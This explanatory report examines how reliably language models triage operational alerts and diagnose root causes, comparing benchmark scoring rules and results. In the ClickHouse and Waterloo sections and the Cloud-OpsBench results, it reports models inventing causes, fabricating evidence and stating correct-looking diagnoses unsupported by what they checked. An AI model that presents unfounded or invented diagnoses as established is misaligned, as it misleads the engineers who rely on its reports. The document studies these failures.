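# How reliable are language models at triaging operational alerts and finding root causes without human review?

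## What does a language model do with an alert, and what counts as being right?

An alert is an automatic notice that a monitored system has crossed a limit or matched a suspicious pattern. Companies that run websites, payment systems or cloud services receive alerts at all hours, and an on-call engineer, the person who must respond when a system fails, decides which ones deserve attention and then looks for what went wrong. Triage is deciding whether to dismiss an alert, so that no human looks at it, or to escalate it to a human, and how urgently. Root-cause analysis (RCA) is the search for the fault that started a failure, rather than the symptoms it produced elsewhere.

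Large language models now do some of the work of triaging alerts and finding root causes. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2023 Microsoft study that trained versions of GPT-3 on the company's private incident reports and had them suggest causes and fixes. Security teams sort alerts about possible attacks in much the same way. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports that security analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day, almost none of which are confirmed break-ins.

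### One alert, from detection to action

In an imaginary online shop, the checkout page has become slow, though nothing is wrong with checkout itself. Checkout calls a payment service, which calls a fraud-check service. At 14:02 somebody changed a setting in the fraud-check service and cut the number of database connections it may hold open from 100 to 5. Requests now queue, so the payment service waits and the checkout page hangs.

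**Detection** usually involves no language model. An ordinary rule triggers the alert, and *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of Google's handbook for reliability engineers, shows how much depends on the rule. An SLO (service level objective) is a target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget. The simplest rule sends an alert whenever the failure rate over the last ten minutes reaches 0.1%. Ten minutes at that rate use only 0.02% of the month's budget, so the rule could fire 144 times a day while the service still met its target. Google instead recommends paging an engineer when a service uses 2% of the budget in one hour, which means failing at 14.4 times the rate the target allows, and opening a ticket for the next working day when it uses 10% in three days. If the operator counts very slow requests as failures, and 12% of the shop's checkout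 requests become that slow at 14:02 while traffic is steady, the one-hour rule fires a little after 14:09.

During **triage**, the model reads the alert: the service, the rule, the time and the measured value. It may also look up context, such as whether the same alert fired and cleared itself last night. It then returns a decision to dismiss or escalate the alert, with an urgency level. An engineer who receives a harmless alert wastes a few minutes before discovering the mistake, but a wrong dismissal may go unnoticed because, as Tsegai and colleagues point out, a closed alert may get no further review.

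During **investigation** the model examines telemetry, the records a running system produces. These are mainly metrics (numbers over time), logs (text events) and traces (the path of a request through services). In the shop, a trace of one slow request shows that nearly all the time passes while payment waits for fraud-check. Metrics for fraud-check show open connections stuck at five. Its logs contain many timeouts, and the configuration history shows a change at 14:02. *ITBench-AA* (2026), Artificial Analysis and IBM's test of models on failures in Kubernetes (software that runs applications across many machines), gives a similar example. The agent goes from the alerts to traces and logs, then to the map of services, and finally to a configuration file, where it finds a network policy that blocks the shop's front end.

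The **diagnosis** is the model's statement of the cause, and the **action** is the response to it, in this case restoring the old setting. A human approves each step before it takes effect in supervised operation, but not in autonomous operation. A wrong diagnosis might lead to a restart of the payment service, which would take time without fixing the problem.

### A single pass or an investigation

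A model can answer in one pass or investigate over several steps. In the single-pass triage that Tsegai and colleagues tested, the model reads the alert, makes a few tool calls and decides. An agent runs a series of queries, using each result to choose the next one.

The volume of data makes root-cause analysis difficult to do in a single pass. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) extracted the telemetry for 30-minute failure windows and got about 2 GB per window, far more than a model can take in at once, so most of it has to be discarded first. *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 335 failures from three companies' systems, kept one reading per minute and 53 of 1,263 types of metric. The prompt was still about 100,000 tokens (word fragments) long. If the fraud-check service's connection count is not among the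 53, the model cannot recover it by reasoning.

Their alternative was a two-part agent. One part decides what to look at, and the other writes and runs Python code over the full data and reports the result. They repeat this until the first part commits to an answer. The agent can reach all the data this way, but Gopal and Krishnan observed that it often skipped some of the available files and tended to settle on the first anomaly it detected. In the shop example, that anomaly could well be the slow checkout page, which is the symptom rather than the root cause.

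Reading supplied files, even with code, also differs from querying a running system. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a train-ticket application in which payments fail because a database has become read-only. A model that receives a folder of logs can search it for rejected writes. An agent that receives only the complaint about payments must decide to look up what the payment service depends on, pick the order service from the results, and request that service's logs. Tests that supply the files don't measure how well a model chooses its queries.

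### Counting triage errors

Suppose a model triages 1,000 alerts, and somebody later establishes which of them were real problems.

| | Real problem | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Dismissed | 20 | 780 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Five measures come out of these counts:

- The base rate is the share of all alerts that are real: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
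- Precision is the share of escalated alerts that are real: 80 of 200, or 40%.
- Recall is the share of real problems that the model escalates: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The miss rate is the share of real problems that it dismisses: 20 of 100, or 20%. It is one minus recall.
- Negative predictive value is the share of dismissed alerts that were in fact harmless: 780 of 800, or 97.5%.

The last figure sounds reassuring beside a miss rate of one in five, though both describe the same 20 alerts. Negative predictive value depends heavily on the base rate. Write b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the share of harmless alerts that the model escalates (120 of 900 here). Then

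negative predictive value = (1 − b)(1 − f) / [(1 − b)(1 − f) + b·m].

If the base rate falls to 1% and the model stays the same, 10 of 1,000 alerts are real, and the model dismisses 2 of them along with 858 harmless ones. Negative predictive value rises to 99.8%, precision falls to under 6%, and the model still misses one real problem in five. A program that dismissed every alert would have a negative predictive value of 99%, so a claim that "99% of closed alerts were harmless" is not very informative without the base rate. Of the 1,247 security alerts on which Tsegai and colleagues tested their agents, 225 belonged to an attack. That base rate of 18% is far above what they describe for working security centers.

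Precision and recall also apply to the rule that raises the alert. Google uses them this way, and a rule has full recall if every significant event sets off an alert. A failure that raises no alert is missing from the table above. If the rule catches 90% of failures, each failure raises one alert, and the model escalates 80% of the real alerts, 72% of failures reach a human. In practice one failure often raises many alerts, and dismissing one does little harm if the model escalates another in time, so the miss rate per alert is not the same as the miss rate per failure.

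### What a diagnosis has to name

Xu and colleagues break a root cause into the component where the failure originated, the reason it failed, and the time it started. For the shop, these are the fraud-check service, a connection limit set too low, and 14:02. "The payment service was slow at 14:09" is a true statement, but as a diagnosis it would get the component, the reason and the time wrong.

Benchmarks differ in how many of these elements they require. OpenRCA's questions require one, two or all three, in seven combinations, and a case scores a point only if every requested element is right. Gopal and Krishnan, who use the same benchmark, accept a start time within 60 seconds of the true one. Wang and colleagues require the component and the fault type but no time. Artificial Analysis and IBM require only the responsible parts of the system. Accuracy figures from different benchmarks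 may therefore describe tasks of quite different difficulty.

The tests also give models help that an on-call engineer does not get. OpenRCA's prompt contains the list of possible components and reasons, the half-hour in which the failure happened and the number of failures in it. The lists let a program check the answer without having to interpret different wordings, but they also make it easier to guess correctly. One of OpenRCA's three datasets has only five distinct failure reasons, so a blind guess at the reason alone is right about one time in five.

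### One answer under several scoring rules

Now let an incident have two true causes, and let the model name both of them plus one innocent component. Is the answer right?

*RCAEval* (2024), a benchmark for methods that rank possible root causes, uses a top-k hit rate. It counts the true causes among the first k names and divides by k or by the number of true causes, whichever is smaller. With k at five, an answer that names both of two true causes and one wrong component scores two divided by two, or 1, so the wrong component doesn't lower the score.

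Artificial Analysis and IBM use a metric they call recall-gated precision. An answer scores 0 if it omits any true cause. Otherwise, its score is the share of the causes it names that are correct, here two of three, or 0.67.

An exact-set rule requires the answer to contain all the true causes and nothing else, so an answer that misses a cause or adds a wrong one scores 0. OpenRCA's scoring has this effect because a case earns nothing when the answer names more or fewer causes than there are.

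| The model names | Top-five hit rate | Recall-gated precision | Exact set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both causes and one innocent component | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Both causes and three innocent components | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| One of the two causes | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Which rule is fair depends on who uses the answer. An engineer with a shortlist of three can rule out the healthy component in a few minutes, so the generous score is about right. If a system automatically restarts every component on the list, it will restart a healthy service too, so the exact-set rule reflects the harm better.

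Even counting innocent components requires judgment. Researchers often create test failures by fault injection, which means breaking a system on purpose so that they know the true cause. In *ITBench-AA*, an agent that names the correct cause loses points if it also names the program that injected the fault, even though that program started the problem. Real incidents have the same ambiguity. One engineer would blame the shop's connection limit, and another would blame the release process that let it through. A benchmark has to use one level of explanation, so some of the answers it marks wrong are correct at another level.

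### Why similar wording is a poor test

Many studies let the model write its diagnosis in free text, then measure how closely the text resembles the cause given in the engineers' post-mortem, the report written after an incident. Some measures count shared words and phrases. Another, BERTScore, uses a small language model to compare words by meaning.

ROUGE-L, a common measure of text overlap, can score a wrong answer higher than a right one. Suppose the shop's post-mortem reads "Checkout requests timed out due to a lowered connection limit in the fraud-check service." One model answers "Checkout requests timed out due to a failed disk in the database service." Another answers "Someone cut the fraud-check connection pool." ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides twice its length by the total number of words in both texts.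 The wrong answer shares ten words with the post-mortem and scores 0.74, while the right one shares two and scores 0.20.

Tran and colleagues found the same thing in real reports. *CloudIR-Bench* contains 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. The model receives the title and a summary of each report, with any sentence that reveals the cause removed, and has to state the cause. In one incident in July 2022, Google's customers could not attach files to support requests. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, the component that spreads traffic over servers. The model attributed the failure to a problem with the "backend service, API, or database" and still scored high. Tran and colleagues explain that post-mortems tend to have the form "A due to B", where A is the visible consequence and B the cause. Because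 the summary already contains A, a model that repeats A and invents B matches much of the reference text.

They then read 375 of the predicted causes, from three models, and judged 99 of them (26.4%) correct. Only 7 of the 99 matched the reference precisely, and most of the others were right but vague. The same three models had average BERTScores of roughly 79 to 82 out of 100, which a reader could easily mistake for percentages of correct answers. BERTScores also vary little. In *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* (2024), six configurations all scored between 0.859 and 0.866.

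The 26.4% also needs careful reading, because the models saw only a short summary and no telemetry. Nothing in a complaint about file uploads points to a load balancer, and an engineer with the same few sentences might do no better. The finding is stronger evidence against the measure than against the models. Tran and colleagues warn that an answer can score high on similarity and still misidentify the cause, but they kept the scores so others could compare results with earlier work. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) adds that similarity scores can hide a partly wrong diagnosis, which matters most when the fault has traveled through several services, as it did in the shop.

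### Correct and justified

Suppose two agents both report that the fraud-check service has had too low a connection limit since 14:02. One followed the trace, saw the connections stuck at five and found the change. The other saw that fraud-check had changed recently and blamed the connection limit because it is a common cause of faults, without checking further. Every scoring rule above scores them the same. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for faults in data pipelines, calls the second kind of success a lucky guess.

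An agent can also gather nearly all the right evidence and still name the wrong component, in which case it scores no better than one that gathered none. Wang and colleagues therefore grade the investigation separately from the answer. They check for evidence closure, meaning that the agent collected every observation needed to confirm its diagnosis. They judge this from the queries it ran and the results it got, ignoring its own account of its reasoning. An on-call engineer checking a live diagnosis has to rely on the same queries and results, since nobody has yet recorded the true cause.

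## How often do models name the correct root cause in benchmark tests?

The best published scores on root-cause benchmarks run from 10% to 87%. Newer models do better than older ones, but much of that range comes from differences in what counts as a complete answer, how much information the model gets about the system, and how the cases are chosen.

### Scores on five benchmarks

The OpenRCA benchmark, by Xu and colleagues, uses 335 failures and 68 GB of telemetry from the AIOps Challenge, a yearly competition in automating software operations. The failures happened in a telecom database, a bank's system and an online market. In the first test, from January 2025, the best model solved 11.3% of the cases. The website LLM Stats lists an OpenRCA score of 34.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Its table, last updated in June 2026, marks that score as self-reported and contains no verified scores. RCAFlow,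 a system published in 2026, turns troubleshooting documents into workflows for the model DeepSeek-V3. Gopal and Krishnan cite its scores as 34% on the market, 40% on the bank and 47% on the telecom system.

*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used fault injection to build 500 new cases and asked 11 models which services were at fault.

In ITBench-AA, Artificial Analysis and IBM give the model a snapshot of a failed Kubernetes system and let it work for up to 100 turns with shell commands. Each model attempts all 59 tasks three times. They kept 19 of the tasks unpublished, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers.

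*ORCA-Bench* (Gong, Choi and colleagues) lets agents query the monitoring tools and read the source code of an online shop with 19 services. Researchers at Traversal, which sells an AI system for this kind of work, led the project with Columbia University and Cornell Tech.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, pooled eight public datasets, including OpenRCA, OpenRCA 2.0 and the IBM data behind ITBench-AA. They screened out defective cases and kept 90, which they named RCAtlas.

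| Benchmark and task | Cases | Scoring rule | Best model | Score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA: component, reason or start time, from files | 335 | All requested elements right | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.3% | January 2025 |
| OpenRCA | 335 | Same | Claude Opus 4.6, self-reported | 34.9% | June 2026 |
| OpenRCA | 335 | Same | DeepSeek-V3 in RCAFlow | 34–47%, by system | 2026 |
| OpenRCA 2.0: services at fault | 500 | Exact set | Average of 11 models | 20.7% | June 2026 |
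| ITBench-AA: Kubernetes parts at fault, from a snapshot | 59 | Recall-gated precision | Claude Opus 4.7 | 47% | May 2026 |
| ITBench-AA | 59 | Same | GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | November 2026 |
| ORCA-bench: causes in a running shop, medium difficulty | 1,079 in all | Every cause named | Best of five models | 25.3% | Undated |
| ORCA-bench, hardest tasks | Part of the 1,079 | Same | Best of five models | 10% | Undated |
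| RCAtlas: component at fault, screened cases | 90 | First name right | GPT-6.1 Sol | 87.0% | October 2026 |

Progress is clearest when models take the same test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 38 of OpenRCA's 335 cases using Xu and colleagues' agent. Gopal and Krishnan reran that agent with GPT-5.2, and it scored between 11% and 29% depending on the system, which works out to 74 cases in total. Claude Opus 4.6's score corresponds to 117. *DataTrace*, from November 2026, still describes strong models as resolving well under half of the benchmark.

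The top score on ITBench-AA rose nine points in six months. On 28 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' running results table, *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, listed GPT-5.6 Sol first at 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview at 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 52.5%. Each task is worth 1.7 points, so the top two are less than one task apart. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model with higher scores on general tests, was not in the top three. It used the fewest turns of any model, about 13 per task. *ITBench*, by Jha et al., reported that models resolved 11.4% of reliability-engineering scenarios in 2025, but Artificial Analysis later built its own version of the test, so the two sets of results do not form a single trend.

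### How complete the answer must be

The 11 models that Fang and colleagues tested on OpenRCA 2.0 found the exact set of faulty services in 20.7% of cases on average. They named at least one faulty service in 76.0% of cases. So in more than half of all cases, the answer included a faulty service but also missed another or included one that wasn't faulty.

RCAtlas has 12 cases from the same dataset, and Bi and colleagues check only whether the first root cause a model names is correct. Three simple set-ups average 72% to 74% across cheaper 2026 models. That is close to the 76.0% and far from the 20.7%, but with only 12 cases the comparison is rough.

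OpenRCA shows the same effect within one test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right in 16.8% of cases when the question required one element, such as the component, and in 9.1% when it required two. None of the models whose results Xu and colleagues split by number of elements solved a case that required all three.

Naming extra root causes also lowers a model's score on ITBench-AA. Artificial Analysis and IBM found that models that investigated for very long tended to do this. In May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 turns per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 took 31 turns and scored 46%.

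Naming only the faulty component sometimes doesn't require a language model. On the 14 OpenRCA cases in RCAtlas, Bi and colleagues also tested NSigma, a statistical method that picks the component with a metric furthest above its normal range. It was right in 57% of cases, while the best of the simple language-model set-ups was right in 65.5%, a difference of about one case. The models had a larger advantage on 33 cases of errors, outages, wrong settings and broken network connections, where NSigma scored 15% and two agents running on GPT-6 Luna, one of the cheaper models, scored 67%. The evidence in those cases was in logs, traces and system events, which NSigma does not use.

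### How the model investigates

The same model can do well or badly depending on the program around it. Bi and colleagues compared three simple set-ups with five published agents designed for root-cause analysis. In the first set-up, a program selects the evidence and the model answers in a single call. In the second, the model writes its own database queries. The third is Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, which writes and runs its own analysis code. The published agents fix part of the investigation in advance, for example by making the model follow a written procedure. Averaged over three cheaper models, the simple set-ups named the right component first in 65% to 77% of cases, and the published agents did so in 16% to 53%.

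An incident in another online shop shows how a fixed procedure can go wrong. The routing entry for the inventory service didn't point to any running copy of it, so every request from the shopping cart failed. The cart produced many errors, but inventory produced none because no requests reached it. An agent called Flow-of-Action matched the incident to a general procedure that doesn't include reading logs, and it blamed the cart. NSigma looks for rising values, so it ranked inventory's falling request count 372nd of 373 metrics. The agent that wrote its own queries searched the logs and found 1,291 lines about refused connections to inventory. It then checked inventory's traffic, which had dropped from about 1,450 requests a minute to none, and correctly named inventory.

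The comparison is not entirely fair to the published agents. Three had no released code, so Bi and colleagues rebuilt them from the papers describing them. Flow-of-Action normally receives the type of fault with the alert and uses it to choose a procedure, but Bi and colleagues withheld the fault type because it would have revealed the answer. They also acknowledge that they did not test whether removing the fixed steps from any one agent improved it.

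Gopal and Krishnan ran that kind of experiment on OpenRCA. Their agent followed five steps: list the anomalies, group them by time, analyze each group, select a cause and review the choice. On one of the market's two deployments, it solved 11 of 78 cases with these steps and 22 without them. Much of the harm seems to have come from one rule, which told the model to prefer the component whose anomaly began first. Deleting only that rule raised the total to 19 and cut the typical error in the start time from 700 seconds to 34. Gopal and Krishnan suggest that the half-hour window often starts while the previous fault is still fading, so the earliest anomaly belongs to the wrong incident, but they did not test this explanation. The gain from dropping all the steps was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons, though it was in the same direction as the results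 on RCAtlas.

Scores also vary between runs. GPT-6 Luna with Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76% on the same 90 cases, so a published score from one run of a cheaper model could easily be several points off. GPT-6.1 Sol varied less, scoring between 86.7% and 87.8%. These ranges don't include the sampling error from testing on only 90 incidents.

An average over several systems can also mislead an operator who runs only one. *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) examines results for 11 systems from three benchmark families and warns against treating the overall winner as a recommendation for one's own system. In RCAtlas, for example, Flow-of-Action loses to all three simple set-ups overall but beats them on the cases from one dataset, RCA-100, where it scores 72% against 67% for Codex.

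### Help that makes the tests easier

An on-call engineer may not know when a failure began, but Bi and colleagues tell every method which period is abnormal, much as OpenRCA provides a half-hour window. Gong and colleagues vary this help in ORCA-bench. Some of their reports describe a specific service failure, and others state only that users have trouble with the site. The delay before anyone notices the failure ranges from minutes to many hours. The best model found all the causes in 25.3% of incidents at medium difficulty and in 10% of the hardest tasks, where the reports were vague. The tasks also differ in delay and in the number of simultaneous faults, so the vague wording may not explain the whole drop.

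Small systems also make a test easier. *RCAEval* injects faults into only five services per system, and Bi and colleagues point out that someone who knew which five would guess right one time in five. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of SOTA RCA Models*, found that simple rules matched or beat the leading methods on four widely used benchmarks. They then built a harder set of 1,430 validated cases, on which 11 methods ranked the right cause first 21% of the time on average, and the best did so 37% of the time. These were data-driven methods built for the task rather than general language models, but the result shows how much an easy test can inflate any method's score.

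Most benchmarks also contain only real failures, so a model never has to conclude that nothing is wrong. Gong and colleagues include control tasks with no injected fault, but their summary gives no separate score for them. That score would matter most to an operator whose alerts are mostly harmless. The summary does report that the weakest of the five models proposed an implausible cause in roughly 40% of incident investigations.

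Agents can scan OpenRCA's gigabytes of telemetry files directly, which removes another difficulty of production work. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* notes that production systems can generate petabytes of telemetry a day, and that investigators there must deal with slow queries and limited bandwidth.

RCAtlas is also easier than live operations because it excludes some kinds of incident that engineers have to deal with all the time. Bi and colleagues rejected 194 of the 542 cases they examined. Some had contradictory labels or missing data, and no model could fairly be expected to solve those. But the most common reason, with 69 cases, was that the period before the fault was already disturbed, and in another 37 the fault began late in the marked period. The 87% is therefore a score for clean, single-component diagnoses with a known time window, and it should not be read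 as a forecast of performance in live operations.

### Missing knowledge that makes them harder

However, the model is at a disadvantage compared with an experienced engineer because it has no memory of how this particular system has failed before. Gopal and Krishnan measured how much such knowledge helps.

They gave a model the correct answer to each case from one of the market's two deployments and had it reconstruct the evidence that led there. They then turned those reconstructions into general rules for recognizing each type of fault, and tied each rule to a specific reading or log entry. Their agent used the rules on the other deployment, which has the same kinds of services and faults but had contributed no cases to the rules. It solved 28 of 78 cases, up from 11. When a model wrote the rules from only the list of faults and the names of the metrics, the agent solved 15. With the rules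 from past failures but without the five fixed steps, the agent solved 33, or 42%.

RCAFlow's results are similar. Its scores add up to 130 of 335 cases solved with its knowledge base and 40 without it, and the lower total is almost the same as the 38 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved in the original test. The knowledge base includes a file of fault-handling rules that comes with OpenRCA's agent, so part of the improvement since January 2025 comes from better use of instructions that were already available.

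A company with good post-mortems could write such rules for its own system. But the evidence for doing so comes from two deployments of one application. The rules would also need revision as the system changed, and they would not cover new types of fault.

Many tests also leave out the system's source code and its record of recent changes. When Gong and colleagues removed the source code, accuracy fell by 9 to 16 percentage points for every model they tested, a large loss when the best score is near 25%. Traversal points out that OpenRCA has no record of software releases, configuration changes or feature flags (switches that turn a function on or off). In the slow checkout page example, the most useful evidence is the change at 14:02, which an OpenRCA agent would not have.

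Gong and colleagues argue that their scores probably overestimate how well models would do in a real company, partly because real systems are larger and engineers build up undocumented knowledge over the years. The size difference supports their argument. The undocumented knowledge supports it less clearly, since a company can write some of it down and give it to the model, which more than doubled the number of solved cases on OpenRCA. They also have a commercial interest in claiming that general models need purpose-built infrastructure, because their firm sells it. OpenRCA 2.0 gives some outside support for the low scores, with an average of 20.7% under a similarly strict rule.

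### Can anyone find the right answer in OpenRCA's data?

Traversal has also made a more basic objection, which is that the telemetry in some OpenRCA cases does not contain enough evidence to identify the cause in the answer key. The company has a commercial interest here too, and its article recommends its own approach, but its examples are specific enough to consider on their merits.

In one case from the bank, the recorded cause is high memory use on a database server, starting at 14:57. According to Traversal, memory use was about 98% before, during and after that time, so nothing in the data marks the start. In another, the recorded cause is a full disk on a web server, but 13 components behave abnormally and many look worse than that server. In a third, two machines show nearly identical patterns, and the one named in the answer key became faster during the incident.

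Xu and colleagues had tried to prevent this. Three engineers checked whether the telemetry supported each recorded cause, and the team removed cases where the telemetry was missing, pointed to a different cause or revealed none, leaving 335 of 412. If Traversal's examples are right, the check missed some unsupported cases. Later screening by Bi and colleagues suggests the problem is fairly common across the field. In 56 of the 542 cases they examined, or about 10%, neither a model acting as judge nor an automatic check found evidence of the fault. That figure is for eight datasets combined, so OpenRCA's own share could be higher or lower.

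Gopal and Krishnan tested this more directly by looking for abnormal metrics on the component in the answer key for 70 cases from the market. They found some in 69 cases, including 65 with abnormal readings within a minute of the recorded start. So the evidence is rarely absent altogether. But the audit started from the correct answer, and an abnormal reading on the right component doesn't help much if a dozen other components have one too. The audit therefore cannot rule out cases like the full disk, where the difficulty is choosing among several candidates. It also did not cover the bank, where all three of Traversal's examples come from.

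Better instructions raised an agent's score on one part of OpenRCA from 14% to 42%. That could not have happened if most of the benchmark's cases were unsolvable, unless the instructions merely helped the agent guess. Missing evidence probably keeps the highest achievable score below 100%, but it does not explain why the first models solved only one case in nine, so an operator can't assume that every unsolved case was a bad question.

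### A comparison with engineers

Human scores on the same incidents would show how hard the incidents are. InfoQ's *Report Finds LLMs Not Yet Ready to Replace SREs in Incident Management* describes a small study by Tomasz Szandała that compared models with site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep software systems running. It used eight types of failure in a test shop. With a plain prompt, Mistral Small was 44% accurate, GPT-4o 52% and Gemini 1.5 58%, while the engineers reached 62%. With better prompts, the models scored between 60% and 74%, while the engineers scored over 80%.

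InfoQ also reports a 2025 test by the database company ClickHouse, in which five models, including GPT-5, investigated four faults. None found the causes consistently without human guidance. Some settled on one explanation without considering others, and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented a cause and then tried to prove it.

Both tests are small, and companies have since replaced the models several times, so the engineers' lead may no longer exist. Their 62% is still useful because it shows that skilled people also get many of these diagnoses wrong when they work from a test system's telemetry. Engineers might also score below 100% on ITBench-AA, so a model that scores 56% may trail them by less than 44 points.

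## When the named cause is correct, does the evidence support it?

Models often name the correct cause without collecting enough evidence to support it. In Cloud-OpsBench, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5 named the right cause in 68% of incidents, but in nearly half of those it had not collected the observations needed to confirm that cause. In most of these cases, it had found a revealing error message and stopped investigating. In a smaller number, its answer was closer to a guess.

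### Scoring the investigation

A grader that checks only the final answer will accept bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) studies this problem in mathematics. It compares models trained to grade solutions using a label for every step with models trained using a single label for the whole solution. The graders trained on step labels did better at every amount of training data tested.

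Incident investigations are harder to grade by steps, because engineers can establish the same fact with different commands and in a different order. To deal with this, OpenRCA 2.0, by Fang and colleagues, records the path along which each fault spread, reconstructed from the injected fault and the telemetry. According to *DataTrace*, they found that in many cases models named the correct cause without grounding it in evidence, and another team found the same problem in agents that write software, calling it a "Lucky Pass".

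Wang and colleagues wanted agents to choose their own queries while all facing the same incident. They collected 57 types of fault from Kubernetes documentation, developer communities and research papers, and injected them into OnlineBoutique, a shop application with 11 services, and TrainTicket, a booking application with 41. Because Kubernetes can repair or route around some faults by itself, a checking agent tested whether each fault had taken effect and caused a visible symptom. Of 800 planned faults, 754 passed.

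Next they saved a snapshot of each incident. They ran 12 diagnostic tools over the failed system's services, machines and source files and stored the responses, an average of 599 per incident for the shop and 1,708 for TrainTicket. An agent that later requests a service's logs gets the stored response, so two agents that send the same query get the same result.

Finally, annotators drew an evidence graph for each incident, listing the facts, called milestones, that lead from the complaint to the fault. Each graph also has a formula for which combinations of milestones are enough. The average graph has three milestones. For each milestone, the annotators searched the stored responses to find every query that would reveal it, so an agent gets credit whichever of those queries it runs. Two experienced reviewers checked each graph, and a third settled disagreements. The reviewers revised 9.4%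 of the graphs.

One incident in the shop shows how the scoring works. A Kubernetes service finds the running copies of a program by their label. The shipping service was looking for copies labeled "shipping_service", but their label was "shippingservice", so it found none. A fault of this kind has four possible milestones:

- M1: the service has no copies to send requests to.
- M2: the label the service looks for.
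- M3: the label the copies carry.
- M4: the application's configuration file, which shows both labels.

The formula is M1 and (M4 or (M2 and M3)). The agent established M1 and M2 and correctly reported that the labels didn't match, but it never looked up the second label. Wang and colleagues' milestone coverage averages over facts joined by "and" and takes the better branch of an "or". The branch with M2 and M3 is half complete, so coverage is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. Evidence closure requires the whole formula, so this run scores zero on closure despite its correct answer. The agent's inference was reasonable, but it remains unconfirmed until somebody reads the second label, because a service can also have no copies when none are running or when they fail their health checks.

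### How many correct answers lacked evidence

Wang and colleagues tested 11 models, allowing 20 steps per incident. GLM-5.1 was the most accurate at identifying both the component and the fault type on the shop, with a score of 0.78, and GPT-5 was the most accurate on TrainTicket, with 0.68.

GPT-5 named the correct cause in 68% of cases on both the shop and TrainTicket. It was right without evidence closure in 33.1% of all cases on the shop and 29.4% on TrainTicket. So about 49% of its correct answers on the shop (33.1/68) and about 43% on TrainTicket (29.4/68) lacked evidence closure.

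Combining these figures with each model's closure rate also gives its accuracy with and without complete evidence.

| Model and system | Right but unclosed, share of all cases | Share of right answers | Accuracy with complete evidence | Accuracy with incomplete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 33.1% | 49% | 90% | 54% |
| GPT-5, TrainTicket | 29.4% | 43% | 96% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, shop | 15.7% | 22% | 88% | 44% |
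| Qwen3-14B, shop | 9.2% | 22% | 61% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B, TrainTicket | 3.9% | 16% | 54% | 6% |

GPT-5 was almost always right when it had all the evidence, and right about half the time when it didn't. Part of that gap comes from faults that are harder both to solve and to document. GPT-5 solved none of TrainTicket's hard faults and collected all the evidence for only 2% of them. Without those faults, its accuracy with incomplete evidence rises to roughly 80%, still well below the 96% it reached with complete evidence. But Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, often collected all the evidence it needed and then drew the wrong conclusion.

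GPT-5's unconfirmed answers were especially common on faults of medium difficulty, such as exceeded quotas and misdirected traffic. On TrainTicket, it solved 89% of these faults but reached closure on only 24%, so at least 73% of those correct answers lacked closure.

The closure figures would mean little if the annotators had overlooked valid ways to reach the answer, so Wang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen correct but unclosed runs from three models. In 73 of them, the agent had stopped at a revealing log message or event without tracing it to its source. In 22, the evidence was ambiguous and the agent had guessed. In the other five, the agent had established the cause by a valid route missing from the graph. If GPT-5's runs resembled this sample, about a tenth of its correct answers were guesses.

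One correct diagnosis, of a delay in the shop's product catalog, looks like a guess. Response time had risen from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds, and the agent blamed an artificial delay in the code. The code did contain a three-second pause, but the agent had never opened the code. Agents in this test receive a list of the allowed components and fault types, which may have helped this one name the exact fault from a vague symptom.

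The program around the model strongly affects how much evidence the model collects. With GLM-5.1 and a limit of 50 tool calls, replacing a basic agent with Codex raised closure on TrainTicket from 0.38 to 0.81 and accuracy from 0.55 to 0.67, but used about 1.6 times as many tokens. More steps don't always help. Qwen3-8B took almost 16 steps per incident on the shop, nearly three times as many as GPT-5, but 45% of its queries were repeats and it reached closure in only 19% of cases.

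### Where the reasoning goes wrong

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, a University of Waterloo study, tested how six open models with 3 to 104 billion parameters reasoned about incidents from OpenRCA's market and one other system. The models received a prepared set of alerts and a map of the system, so they didn't have to search raw telemetry or write code, and their errors would mostly reflect reasoning. They had to give three ranked explanations, each with a component, a fault type and the path the failure took.

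Accuracy was low across the 48,000 runs. The best model included the right component and fault type among its three explanations in 36% of runs on the easier system and 9% on the market system. These models are far weaker than the current leaders, so the kinds of mistakes they made are more informative than how often they made them.

The researchers compiled a list of 16 reasoning failures from 170 outputs. Some could occur in any subject, such as fabricating evidence or placing an effect before its cause. Others are specific to diagnosis, such as blaming the component that reports a symptom. A third group concerns how the investigation is conducted, such as repeating a plan without making progress. GPT-5 then labeled 3,073 reasoning records using the list and found about five failures in each.

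Four of them were the clearest predictors of a wrong answer:

- fixing on one explanation too early;
- repeating steps or stalling;
- choosing evidence arbitrarily;
- keeping a belief after later evidence contradicts it.

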